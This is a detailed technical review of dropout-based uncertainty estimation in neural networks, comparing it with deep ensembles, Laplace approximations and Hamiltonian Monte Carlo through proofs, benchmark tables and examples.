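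Rosso and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 language model, with a dropout rate of 0.1, to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. The task has no noise, so a network that has learned the rule should have no uncertainty of either kind. The training sets contained from 5% to 90% of the possible sums. After extensive training, all the uncertainty measures fell clearly as the training set grew, apart from a slight rise at the largest size, which the researchers attribute to how training converged and to limitations of dropout sampling. The pattern was not clear earlier in training.

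They conclude more broadly that even large data sets usually leave meaningful epistemic uncertainty. Their results with fixed-rate dropout are weak evidence for this, because some spread would probably remain even with unlimited data. Their results with deep ensembles and sampling methods, which also followed power laws, are better evidence.

### Whether the variance should fall as 1/*n*

The 1/*n* rule assumes that the data can identify a single best setting of the weights. Neural networks violate this assumption because, for example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives different weights but exactly the same function. Missing the 1/*n* rule is therefore not enough reason to fault dropout.

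A linearised Laplace approximation replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around its trained weights. In a small test by Rosso and colleagues, its epistemic variance approached the 1/*n* decline whatever the strength of the prior. Each example adds to the curvature of the total loss, and more curvature makes the Gaussian over the weights narrower. Dropout at a fixed rate has no step that adds up examples in this way.

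Uncertainty estimates from methods other than dropout can also level off as data accumulate. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained ensembles of language models that predict text one character at a time. The disagreement between models that differed only in their random seed changed little once the training text exceeded about 25 bytes per parameter.

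Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also argue that disagreement between networks captures only part of a model's epistemic uncertainty. If no network of a given size can represent the true answer, all of them may make the same error, which would not show up as disagreement. They interpret the power laws of Rosso and colleagues as describing only the part that disagreement captures. A score that fell to zero with more data could therefore be as misleading as one that stayed too high.

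Given these findings, the score need not follow the 1/*n* rule, but adding relevant examples should still lower it on similar inputs by enough to matter. A user can check this by training on a quarter, half and all of the data, with the same number of training steps each time, and comparing the scores on a fixed set of inputs. For a classifier, the comparison should include the spread of the raw scores. The check takes two extra training runs, which is far less work than labelling more data based on a score that doesn't respond to it.

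### Choosing between actions

An agent that explores by Thompson sampling acts on one random draw from its posterior at a time, so it settles on the best action only if the draws become more alike as it gathers data.

Suppose two actions have average rewards of 10 and 9.5, and a separate one-layer network with 500 units and a dropout rate of 0.2 has learned each value. An agent that draws one dropout mask for each network and picks the action with the higher output will choose the worse action about 5% of the time, even after a million rounds. If the rewards have noise of standard deviation 1 and the prior is flat, an agent using the exact posterior would choose the worse action about 13% of the time after trying each action ten times, and about 0.02% of the time after trying each a hundred times.

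This matches the maze experiment by Gal and Ghahramani, in which the dropout agent kept making random moves. Gal and colleagues cite that experiment as an example of the effect of a fixed dropout rate. They also tried learned rates on a different task, balancing a pendulum on a moving cart. The learned rates and the epistemic uncertainty both fell as the agent gathered data, but its total reward only matched that of an earlier agent with a fixed rate of 0.1.

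*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) reports a larger comparison on contextual bandits, problems in which an agent sees some information, picks one of several actions and learns the reward for that action only. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units. One alternative to dropout, NeuralLinear, uses a network to extract features from the input and then applies exact Bayesian linear regression to them, so its uncertainty does shrink as rewards come in.

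The hardest test was an artificial problem called the wheel. Each input is a random point in a disc of radius 1, and there are five actions. One safe action always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1, except in the outer ring of the disc, where one of them, depending on the quadrant, gives about 50. The ring covers 75% of the disc when its inner radius is 0.5, and about 10% when it is 0.95.

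The table shows the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action, on a scale where random choice scores 100. Lower is better in every column. The mean rank is taken over all the problems. The researchers tuned some versions on a different problem, deciding whether to eat a mushroom.

| Method | Mean rank | Wheel, radius 0.5 | Wheel, radius 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, default settings | 28.7 | 25 | 105 |
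| Ordinary network, tuned | 29.8 | 9 | 74 |
| Dropout, default settings | 30.5 | 44 | 108 |
| Dropout, tuned | 20.3 | 8 | 63 |
| NeuralLinear, default settings | 22.0 | 1 | 11 |
| NeuralLinear, tuned | 22.4 | 1 | 10 |
| Random choice | 51.0 | 100 | 100 |

With default settings, dropout did no better than an ordinary network that always took the action with the highest predicted reward. On the harder wheel it scored 108, which is worse than random choice. An agent that always took the safe action would do even worse there, at about 120, because it would never get the large reward, which random choice finds in one of every five visits to the ring. The dropout agent's score therefore suggests that it was stuck on the safe action much of the time.

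The wheel agent explored too little, while the maze agent explored for too long. A spread that does not track the amount of data can cause both failures, because it can be too narrow when the agent has seen little data and too wide when it has seen a lot. In a network without a final bias term, the spread also depends on the predicted value, which could reduce early exploration further. An action with a predicted reward near zero would have almost no spread, so the agent would rarely try it again.

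The benchmark does not prove that the dropout variance caused the poor results, because Riquelme and colleagues used dropout both to train the networks and to choose actions. They acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects without a version that used dropout only in training. Tuning also helped a great deal. The tuned version of dropout had a better mean rank than either version of NeuralLinear in the table, though a third version, tuned on data from space shuttle flights, did better, with a mean rank of 17.4. On many problems, the ordinary randomness of training provided enough exploration, so the quality of the uncertainty estimates hardly mattered.

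Some tasks need exploration that stays consistent over many steps. Osband and colleagues built a family of such tasks, in which an agent must make the right choice *N* times in a row to get a reward of 1. Each correct move before the reward brings a small penalty. An agent that explores at random at every step needs on the order of 2ᴺ attempts, or about a million when *N* is 20. Dropout performed poorly on these tasks. The method that coped with large *N* was an ensemble in which each network had its own fixed random function added to its output, and the agent followed one network for a whole attempt.

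Part of the difficulty in such tasks would remain without dropout, because agents often learn the value of a situation from their own estimate of the next one's value. Suppose the next value is uncertain, with mean μ and variance *s*², and training fits an independent Gaussian estimate to it by squared error. The expected error is the squared difference between the means plus both variances, so the best fit has the right mean and a variance of zero. The agent then treats the current value as certain, although it depends entirely on an uncertain one. Osband and colleagues show that this happens even with exact inference at each step, so a dropout rate that responded perfectly to data would not fix it.

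Controllers that plan with a learned model of how a machine moves have a related problem. According to *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), drawing new random masks for every prediction can add unnecessary epistemic uncertainty where data are plentiful, which can make the controller unstable. The paper's alternative is to draw a fixed set of masks at the start of each attempt and use a random selection of more than half of them for each prediction. Reusing masks makes the predictions steadier, but it does not by itself make their spread depend on how much data the model has seen.

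## Is the variance high where data are missing?

An input may lie beyond the range of the training data, like the later years in the carbon dioxide experiment described earlier, or in a gap between training examples, with none close by. Dropout variance often rises beyond the data, though not necessarily because data are missing there. In a gap it often stays low, and a proof for networks with one hidden layer shows that it cannot exceed the larger of its values at the two ends.

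Gaps in the data matter in practice. For example, an engineer who has tested a machine at low and high temperatures may want to know whether a medium temperature is worth testing. Measurements spread over space and time have similar gaps. The standard regression benchmarks don't test whether the variance is high in such gaps. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that these benchmarks pick their test examples at random from the whole data set, so a typical test example has close neighbours in the training set.

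### A proof for one hidden layer

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the dropout variance of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and no dropout on the inputs, is a convex function of the input. This means that between any two inputs, the graph of the variance never rises above the straight line joining its values at those inputs.

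The network's output is

f(x) = b + Σ zᵢwᵢhᵢ(x), where hᵢ(x) = relu(uᵢ·x + vᵢ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if unit *i* is on and 0 if it is off, and training has fixed everything else. The proof has four steps:

1. For a given input, only the switches zᵢ are random. They are independent and each has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the dropout variance is V(x) = *p*(1 − *p*) Σ wᵢ²hᵢ(x)².
2. The square of relu(a) is 0 when a is negative and a² when it is positive. Its slope is 0 and then 2a, which never decreases, so the square is convex in a.
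3. Along any straight line through the input space, uᵢ·x + vᵢ changes at a constant rate. Each hᵢ(x)² is therefore convex in x as well.
4. Adding convex functions with non-negative coefficients gives a convex function, so V is convex.

Now take two inputs A and B, and a point R that lies a fraction *t* of the way from A to B. Convexity gives

V(R) ≤ (1 − *t*)V(A) + *t*V(B) ≤ the larger of V(A) and V(B)

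The variance inside a gap can therefore never exceed the larger of the variances at its two ends. The usual rescaling of the active units only multiplies V by a constant, so the argument still holds.

The proof does not depend on how training found the weights, so a better optimiser, a different prior, another dropout rate or more data would not help. It covers every activation function whose square is convex, which excludes tanh because its square levels off at 1.

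Suppose a network has two hidden units, relu(x) and relu(−x), both with an output weight of 1. The dropout rate is 0.5 and there is no rescaling. For any input other than zero, exactly one unit is active and its value is |x|, so the variance is 0.25x². If the training data lie at x = −1 and x = 1, the variance is 0.25 at both points but 0 midway between them, where every dropout mask gives an output of 0. A third unit with a constant output of *c* would add 0.25*c*² to the variance at every input, so the variance would still be lower in the middle than at the data.

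This example also shows why a band that widens beyond the data is weak evidence that the method detects missing data. At x = 10 the variance is 25, and with the same weights it would still be 25 if the training data ran from −20 to 20. The variance of a one-layer network is a convex function of the input, so unless it is constant, the band widens without limit in some direction, whatever the data are.

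### Why a gap needs weights that vary together

In their earlier paper, Foong and colleagues explain what a network needs to be certain at both ends of a gap in the data and uncertain inside it. Changing one weight enough to alter the output in the gap usually alters the output at the data too, so other weights have to change to cancel the effect at the data.

For example, three ReLU units can form a triangular bump, relu(x + 1) − 2relu(x) + relu(x − 1), which is 1 at x = 0 and 0 from x = ±1 outwards. Suppose the data at x = ±1 don't determine how much of this bump to add, and the amount has mean 0 and variance 1. Then the output variance is 1 in the middle of the gap and 0 at the data. This requires the three output weights to change in the ratio 1 : −2 : 1. If they varied independently with the same variances (1, 4 and 1), the output variance would still be 1 in the middle but 8 at the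 data point x = 1. Dropout switches units on and off independently, so in a single layer it can't add or remove the bump as a whole.

A convex variance can be correct, as it is for the exact posterior in Bayesian linear regression. To find out whether dropout or the model causes it, Foong and colleagues compared dropout with near-exact inference for the same type of network and the same prior. The data formed two clusters in a plane, and the network had 50 hidden units. The references were Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process that such a network approaches as its hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. Both gave almost identical results, with much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Dropout's uncertainty was as low between the clusters as at the data.

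This comparison avoids the mismatched priors that weakened the curve-fitting test by Djupskås and colleagues. The posterior for this network has higher uncertainty in the gap, but dropout does not reproduce that increase.

### What a second hidden layer makes possible

In principle, the restriction disappears with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that for any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function on a bounded region, some dropout network with two hidden layers approximates both as closely as desired. This holds for every dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1, although the network may have to be very wide.

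In this construction, a single unit in the second layer computes a whole bump, so dropout adds or removes the bump by switching that unit on or off. Two identical units of this kind have output weights of 1 and −1. When both are on or both are off, their total contribution is zero. When only one is on, it adds or subtracts its value *a*(x). The average contribution is zero and the variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*(x)². At a dropout rate of 0.5, a bump with a height of 1.41 gives a variance of 1 in the middle of the gap and 0 at the data.

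A separate group of many identical units, each with a small output weight, supplies the mean. Dropout turns these units on and off at random, but the effects mostly average out, so they add little variance. Dropout in the first layer would disturb both parts, so the construction copies the first-layer units many times with smaller weights.

The result fails if dropout also acts on the inputs. Suppose a network has one input, which dropout removes with probability *p*. Whenever that happens, the output is the same for every value of the input. Foong and colleagues use this to show that if the standard deviation is below ε at two inputs, the mean predictions there can differ by at most

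2ε√(2/*p*)

At a dropout rate of 0.5, if the standard deviation is at most ε at two points, the mean predictions there can differ by at most 4ε. If the means are 10 apart, the standard deviation must therefore be at least 2.5 at one of the points, however many examples the network has seen at both. The limit holds for networks of any depth. With several input variables, it still applies to pairs of points that differ in only one variable, but for other pairs it quickly becomes too weak to matter.

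This exception applies to the Bayesian derivation, because Gal and Ghahramani's equivalence requires dropout before every layer of weights, including the first. Dropout that meets this condition therefore cannot represent some simple combinations of mean and variance.

### Training does not find the good solutions

The two-layer proof shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, Foong and colleagues trained networks on the same two clusters. The networks had one to ten hidden layers of 50 units and a dropout rate of 0.05. They then divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by dropout's at 300 points on the line between the clusters. A ratio of 1 means that the two match, and a ratio of 10 means that dropout's error bar is ten times too narrow, judged against the Gaussian process.

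The ratio was often around 10 between the clusters, where dropout was overconfident, and somewhat below 1 at the clusters, where it was too uncertain. Extra layers did not help. With a narrower prior, the networks were less overconfident between the clusters but more underconfident at them, especially the deeper networks. Dropout was also overconfident between randomly placed clusters in five dimensions.

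Foong and colleagues tested whether the variance is low in the gap only because the optimiser fails to find weights that give higher variance there. They started a two-layer network from weights that already gave nearly the right mean and variance. They then gradually changed the objective from the one used to find those weights to the ordinary dropout loss, and trained for another 100,000 steps. The extra uncertainty in the gap disappeared. They conclude that the objective causes at least part of the problem.

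The form of the loss suggests why, since nothing in it maintains the variance in the gap. The pair of cancelling units adds nothing to the mean prediction, and the gap has no training examples, so the units' variance there does not affect the error. Weight decay pulls their weights towards zero. The entropy term favours more spread, but it is constant at a fixed dropout rate and so does not offset the decay.

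### A case where the score chose the wrong examples

Foong and colleagues also measured the practical harm with active learning on the Naval data set, which has 11,934 examples about ship propulsion maintenance, with 14 inputs each. Most of the variation in the inputs lies along a single direction, so many points lie roughly between others. They chose this data set because they had already seen active learning fail on it, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are.

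Each run began with five random labelled examples. The model then picked the example with the highest variance, received its label and trained again from scratch, 50 times in all. The table shows the error on held-out data, averaged over 20 runs. A model that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1.

| Method | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
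| Gaussian process, chosen examples | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random examples | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Dropout, chosen examples | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Dropout, random examples | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Compared with choosing examples at random, choosing them by variance cut the Gaussian process's error to about a third but tripled the error of the one-layer dropout network. Deeper dropout networks did about as well either way, except for an improvement of roughly 10% with three layers. The fair comparison is within each method, because dropout's predictions were worse than the Gaussian process's even when both learned from random examples.

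The Gaussian process took examples from the corners of every cluster, while the dropout network missed some clusters entirely, though it did sometimes pick clusters near the centre of the data. As the previous section described, the network's main fault was that its variance stayed high at clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it kept returning to them and used up labels that were needed elsewhere.

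### Tests on simple curves

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, compared ten methods with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a wavy curve. The training set had 80 points in two outer regions and only two points in the middle. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, and every method used the true noise level. The researchers counted how many of 200 evenly spaced test points fell inside each method's 95% interval.

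| Method | Points inside the 95% interval | Average width of the interval | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86% | 1.79 | 0.85 |
| Dropout | 60% | 1.64 | 1.45 |

Dropout's intervals were only 8% narrower on average, but they missed far more points. They were too narrow in the middle, where data were sparse, and the predictions were also further from the truth. Neither an average width nor a single correction factor for the whole data set would have revealed that the intervals were too narrow in the middle.

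A second task from the same paper shows why a good benchmark score is not evidence of a good posterior. The data followed a smooth cubic curve but had a gap in the middle. Probabilistic backpropagation, one of the Bayesian methods from the regression benchmarks, gave the same mean prediction as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but far less uncertainty in the gap. Its log-likelihood on test data was still better, at −0.25 against −0.42, because the curve happened to do nothing unusual in the gap. Some of the log-likelihoods that made dropout look competitive could also be due to luck.

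A fairer benchmark would put its test examples in a gap in the training data. In their earlier paper, Foong and colleagues sorted a data set by one of its inputs, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the rest, then repeated this for every input. On two standard data sets, energy efficiency and Naval, an ordinary network's average log-likelihood was dozens or hundreds of nats below that of the best method. They did not test dropout on these splits, but the same procedure can be used with any dropout network and table of data.

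Djupskås and colleagues tested dropout both in a gap within the training data and beyond its ends. Their curves combined a sine wave with a random quadratic, and the training inputs ran from −1.3 to 1.3 with none between −0.5 and 0.5. With 15, 50 and 150 training points, the dropout band stayed nearly flat across the gap and beyond the ends, unlike the bands of the Gaussian process and the sampled Bayesian network. In places, the dropout band was narrower where data were missing than where they were present. Increasing the noise widened it across the whole range, including the gap, but did not change this pattern.

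The dropout networks had two hidden layers, so the convexity proof doesn't apply to them. The flat band fits the evidence that training fails to find the better solutions that a second layer allows. In a test with two inputs, the training data surrounded a circular hole. The dropout network had 10,000 examples and the Gaussian process had 500. Dropout's errors were large inside the hole, but its variance was again no higher there.

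Training the same network from different random seeds gave quite different curves. The mean squared error of four such networks ranged from 0.14 to 0.33, although their bands had much the same shape. When Djupskås and colleagues combined the predictions of differently seeded networks, the band widened in the gap and beyond the ends, because the networks disagreed most there. The result was even closer to the Bayesian references when they trained the networks without dropout, so the improvement seems to come mostly from the different seeds rather than the masks.

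These experiments used small networks, with 32 units per layer for curves and 124 for two inputs, and a single dropout rate of 0.15. Wider networks or a learned dropout rate might behave differently. Djupskås and colleagues limit their published conclusion to dropout as they implemented it and call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method.

Other small tests have also gone somewhat better for dropout. The survey *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) compared dropout with a Gaussian process and found that dropout's variance was typically higher away from the data, but also unnecessarily high among the data. It suggests that better settings could improve this. In Gal and Ghahramani's test on the sun's output, a deep ReLU network's uncertainty rose in the gaps, but not by enough. So a deeper dropout network can show more uncertainty in a gap, but users can't rely on this without checking.

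### Image classifiers and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

It is hard to say what lies between two photographs, so research on image classifiers mostly addresses the broader question of how close a method's predictions are to those of the posterior. For years nobody could answer this for networks of realistic size. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, using 512 specialised chips. The computation equalled more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training images and produced 720 weight settings from three separate runs.

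These samples serve as a reference for the posterior, but no test can guarantee that such a method has found every important region of the weight space. Some weights still differed systematically between runs. The predictions were more consistent than the weights. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the pooled runs showed little more variation than a single run.

Izmailov and colleagues measure how close two methods' predictions are in two ways. Agreement is the share of test images for which both methods rank the same class first. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, averaged over the images. If one method gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, their total variation is 0.1. Between one run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the other two, agreement was 94.0% and total variation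 was 0.074, which is roughly the best any other method could achieve.

The earlier comparison of cheaper methods did not include dropout. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander, 2022) used the published samples to fill part of that gap. Balabanov and colleagues trained 50 networks with dropout, drew one mask for each and averaged the predictions. For comparison, they averaged the predictions of 50 networks trained without dropout. They tested both on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on versions with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths.

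| | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 50 ordinary networks | 50 dropout networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images: agreement with HMC | – | 92.5% | 94.1% |
| Clean images: total variation from HMC | – | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Clean images: accuracy | 90.7% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Corrupted images: agreement with HMC | – | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| Corrupted images: total variation from HMC | – | 0.206 | 0.164 |
| Corrupted images: accuracy | 71.1% | 78.5% | 76.3% |

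On clean images, the dropout networks were about as close to the reference as the reference's own runs were to each other. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, agreement with the reference was 77.2% using dropout and 71.4% without it. These are the best results for dropout in any comparison with a near-exact posterior.

These results don't validate dropout sampling as people normally use it. It usually draws 50 masks from one network, whereas Balabanov and colleagues trained 50 separate networks, which takes about 50 times as much training. They also tuned the dropout rates to match the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results, which can't be done without those results. On a toy problem with two inputs and two classes, ordinary dropout made the ensemble worse. Agreement and total variation also compare only the average predictions. Two methods could match on both measures and still differ in how much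 their individual passes disagree, and dropout sampling uses that disagreement as its warning.

### When the near-exact posterior does badly

On the corrupted images in the table, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference, was unexpectedly the least accurate of the three methods. The dropout networks were closer to it than the ordinary networks were, and were also less accurate. Izmailov and colleagues had found the same weakness in their near-exact posterior. Across all the corruptions, it was no more accurate than a single ordinary network, with both at about 71%. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single network.

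*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to inputs that never vary in training. In the standard set of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. Whatever weight the first layer gives such a pixel, the product is zero, so the data carry no information about that weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent, that weight's posterior is the same as its prior.

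This causes trouble only when a test image has noise in its corners. Each sampled network then multiplies the noise by random weights. If 100 corner pixels take the value 1 and their weights have a standard deviation of 1, they add a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 to a unit's input, which can easily exceed the digit's contribution. Weight decay prevents this in an ordinary network because it shrinks weights towards zero unless they improve the fit.

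The same thing happens with any fixed linear relation between the inputs, such as two pixels that are always equal. In the digit experiments, one version of the near-exact posterior did no better than random guessing when the images had fog or a change in brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. The researchers reduced the problem with a new prior that keeps the first-layer weights small in directions where the training data never vary.

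There is some support for the defence that the posterior is right to be uncertain about a kind of image it has never seen. When Izmailov and colleagues used low confidence to pick out images from other data sets, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did slightly better than a deep ensemble. In pairs of one familiar image and one house number, it gave the house number the lower confidence 88% of the time, against 85% for the ensemble. But its uncertainty did not make up for its errors on corrupted images, where Balabanov and colleagues found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.079 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.042 for the ordinary networks.

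Closeness to the posterior is not a sufficient standard for judging dropout, because the usual independent Gaussian prior on weights often makes poor assumptions about inputs unlike the training data. This objection weakens the results on gaps less than it would weaken a measure of distance from a reference alone. On the Naval data, the Gaussian process's higher uncertainty between clusters led to better choices and a lower error on held-out examples, which is a benefit whether or not the posterior is a good standard.

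The black pixels also show a weakness in dropout itself. If weight decay has reduced a pixel's weights to zero, they remain zero under every mask, so noise in that pixel changes neither the prediction nor the dropout variance. This protects accuracy when the pixel is irrelevant, but it also means the network will ignore, without any rise in the variance, something new and important, such as an object in a part of the frame that was always empty during training.

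## How it compares with deep ensembles and the Laplace approximation

Deep ensembles and the Laplace approximation each avoid a fault of dropout sampling. The disagreement within an ensemble does not depend on a dropout rate, and the variance from a Laplace approximation shrinks with more training data. In most tests under distribution shift, ensembles have given better predictions than dropout, but training them takes several times as much computation. The results for Laplace are more mixed.

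### How deep ensembles work

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training several copies of a network, five by default, and averaging their predictions. Each copy starts from different random weights and trains on the full data set in a different random order. Results were worse when each copy trained on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

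For numerical predictions, each network outputs a mean and a noise variance. The ensemble averages the means and splits its uncertainty into noise and disagreement, as dropout sampling does, but with networks in place of masks. Suppose five networks predict means of 8, 10, 10, 10 and 12, each with a noise variance of 1. The average is 10, and the variance of the means (dividing by five) is 1.6, so the total variance is 2.6.

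People had often estimated uncertainty solely from how much several networks' predictions disagreed, with each network trained only to reduce squared error. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on 20 points from a noisy cubic curve and got better uncertainty estimates when the networks also learned the noise variance. Combining the networks into an ensemble helped most far from the training data.

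The networks disagree because the loss has many separate low regions, or basins. Training moves downhill from wherever it starts, so different starts usually end in different basins. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this explanation to Stanislav Fort and colleagues (2020), who also found that the networks produced by different dropout masks stay close to a single solution. Training networks separately helps because they tend to learn different functions, not just different weights. These functions agree on the training examples and differ elsewhere. This fits the curve-fitting tests in the previous section, where networks with different seeds disagreed most in the gap.

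A small ensemble gives a noisy estimate of its own spread. The variance across five networks is typically off by 71%, the same as for five dropout passes, according to the sampling error formula from the first section. A dropout user can reduce this error by running more passes, but adding a network to an ensemble requires another full training run.

### The dispute over whether ensembles are Bayesian

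Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. They argue that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and gradually picks it out, whereas an ensemble combines models, which can help when none is true. They also suggest that dropout is more plausibly an ensemble of networks with shared weights than a posterior, at least when its rate is not tuned to the training data, because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data.

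Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, reject the contrast between deep ensembles and Bayesian methods. Every practical method for neural networks only approximates the posterior, so they propose ranking methods by how close their predictions come to the exact Bayesian ones. Computation usually limits users to 10 to 100 weight settings. Wilson and Izmailov argue that, with so few, it is better to pick settings that fit the data well and give different functions than to draw at random from the posterior, which risks near-duplicates. Training the network several times separately roughly achieves this, while taking more samples from one basin mostly repeats the same predictions.

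Those who treat deep ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference also have answers to the usual objections. An ensemble does have a prior, because weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights. Weighting the networks equally is reasonable if they all reach a similar loss. Even an unlimited number of networks would not recover the exact posterior, but neither would unlimited samples from a Laplace approximation.

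Their argument most relevant to dropout is that as data accumulate and the posterior narrows to a single model, the ensemble narrows with it, while dropout sampling does not. The claim about dropout matches the fixed-rate calculation given earlier, but the one about ensembles is too strong as a general rule. Disagreement among the character-level language models described earlier stayed about the same once their training text was large enough.

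Whether deep ensembles are called Bayesian matters less than it seems, because the label doesn't change their predictions. It affects whether their good results count as evidence for or against Bayesian methods.

### How the Laplace approximation works

A Laplace approximation starts from a network that someone has already trained in the ordinary way. Write L(w) for the total loss, meaning the negative log-likelihood of all the data plus the negative log of the prior. Training finds weights w* at or near a minimum of L, where the slope is zero. Close to that point the loss is approximately a bowl:

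L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The matrix H holds the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises in each direction. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L(w)), so approximating the loss by a quadratic around its minimum w* gives a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹. The variance is small in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data constrain the weights tightly there, and large in directions where the loss is flat.

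To make predictions from the Gaussian, a user can sample weights from it and run the network with each sample, or treat the network as linear around w*. In the linear case, the variance of the output is g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x), where g(x) is the gradient of the output at x with respect to the weights.

The total loss is a sum over examples, so its curvature is too:

H = H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ + *l*²I

Here Hᵢ is the contribution of example *i*, *l* is the length-scale of the prior, and I is the identity matrix. In a direction where each example contributes an average curvature of *h*, the variance is about

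1 / (*nh* + *l*²)

With enough data this falls as 1/*n*, which the variance of dropout at a fixed rate need not do.

The one-weight regression from the section on objections shows how differently the three methods can behave. With *n* examples, let the outputs sum to *n* + 1, so the best weight is always 1. The table gives the standard deviation of the weight.

| Examples | Exact posterior | Laplace | Dropout, rate 0.5 | Ensemble |
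|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 999 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |

The Laplace approximation is exact here because the posterior is Gaussian. The ensemble has no spread because the loss has only one minimum and every network converges to it. Wilson and Izmailov accept that ensembles are often a poor approximation when the posterior has a single peak, but they reply that the posteriors of neural networks have far more peaks than anyone could find by retraining.

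Gillis and Trappenberg mention a variant that pulls each network towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. In the one-weight example with 99 examples, this gives a standard deviation of 0.01, still ten times too small. Adding fresh noise to each network's training answers as well would raise it to the correct 0.1.

Laplace also behaves differently from dropout when an input never varies in training. Suppose a linear model has a second input that was always zero. The training examples add no curvature for its weight, so the weight's variance stays at the prior's 1/*l*², while weight decay keeps the weight itself at zero. If the input is 1 at test time, Laplace does not change the prediction but adds 1/*l*² to its variance. Dropout adds no variance, as with the black pixels in the previous section. The variance Laplace adds is a warning that the input is unfamiliar,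 but its size depends entirely on the width of the prior.

### Smaller versions of the curvature matrix

The main practical difficulty is the size of the curvature matrix H, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Gillis and Trappenberg describe two common ways around this, and *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger and colleagues, 2021) made them practical for already trained networks.

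The last-layer version treats the weights in every earlier layer as known exactly. A last layer with 512 inputs and 10 classes has 5,120 weights, so its matrix has about 26 million entries, which is manageable. A closed-form formula can then give the prediction and its uncertainty in a single pass. Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that even this limited treatment reduces the overconfidence of ReLU networks. But it cannot capture uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute. For example, if those layers ignore a pixel that was always black in the training data, changing that pixel has no effect on the uncertainty estimate.

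The factored version keeps all the layers but simplifies each layer's part of the matrix. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, that part has 69 billion entries. The approximation replaces it with the Kronecker product A ⊗ B, in which every entry of A multiplies a full copy of B. One of these matrices describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the loss responds to its outputs. Both are 512 by 512, so together they have about half a million entries.

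Both versions describe a single basin with a Gaussian. Wilson and Izmailov consider this the central weakness of Laplace, because weights from one basin usually give very similar functions. In their view, a Laplace approximation could match the width of its basin exactly and still miss most of the disagreement between functions in the posterior.

### Early comparisons under distribution shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared dropout sampling with ensembles of ten networks on images, text, genetic sequences and online advertising, but did not test the Laplace approximation. For the image tests, they distorted the pictures in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. For the advertising tests, they took 37 million records and replaced more and more of the category labels with random ones. They used 128 dropout passes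 in both cases.

The table shows two of their measures, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so it reflects accuracy as well as calibration. The calibration gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy. The medians and upper quartiles cover all the shifted versions of each data set, so the upper quartile shows results on the harder cases.

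| Data and measure | Ordinary network | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: Brier score, median | 0.425 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10: calibration gap, median | 0.127 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10: calibration gap, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet: Brier score, median | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet: calibration gap, median | 0.102 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet: calibration gap, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
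| Advertising: Brier score, median | 0.385 | 0.373 | 0.366 |
| Advertising: calibration gap, median | 0.097 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
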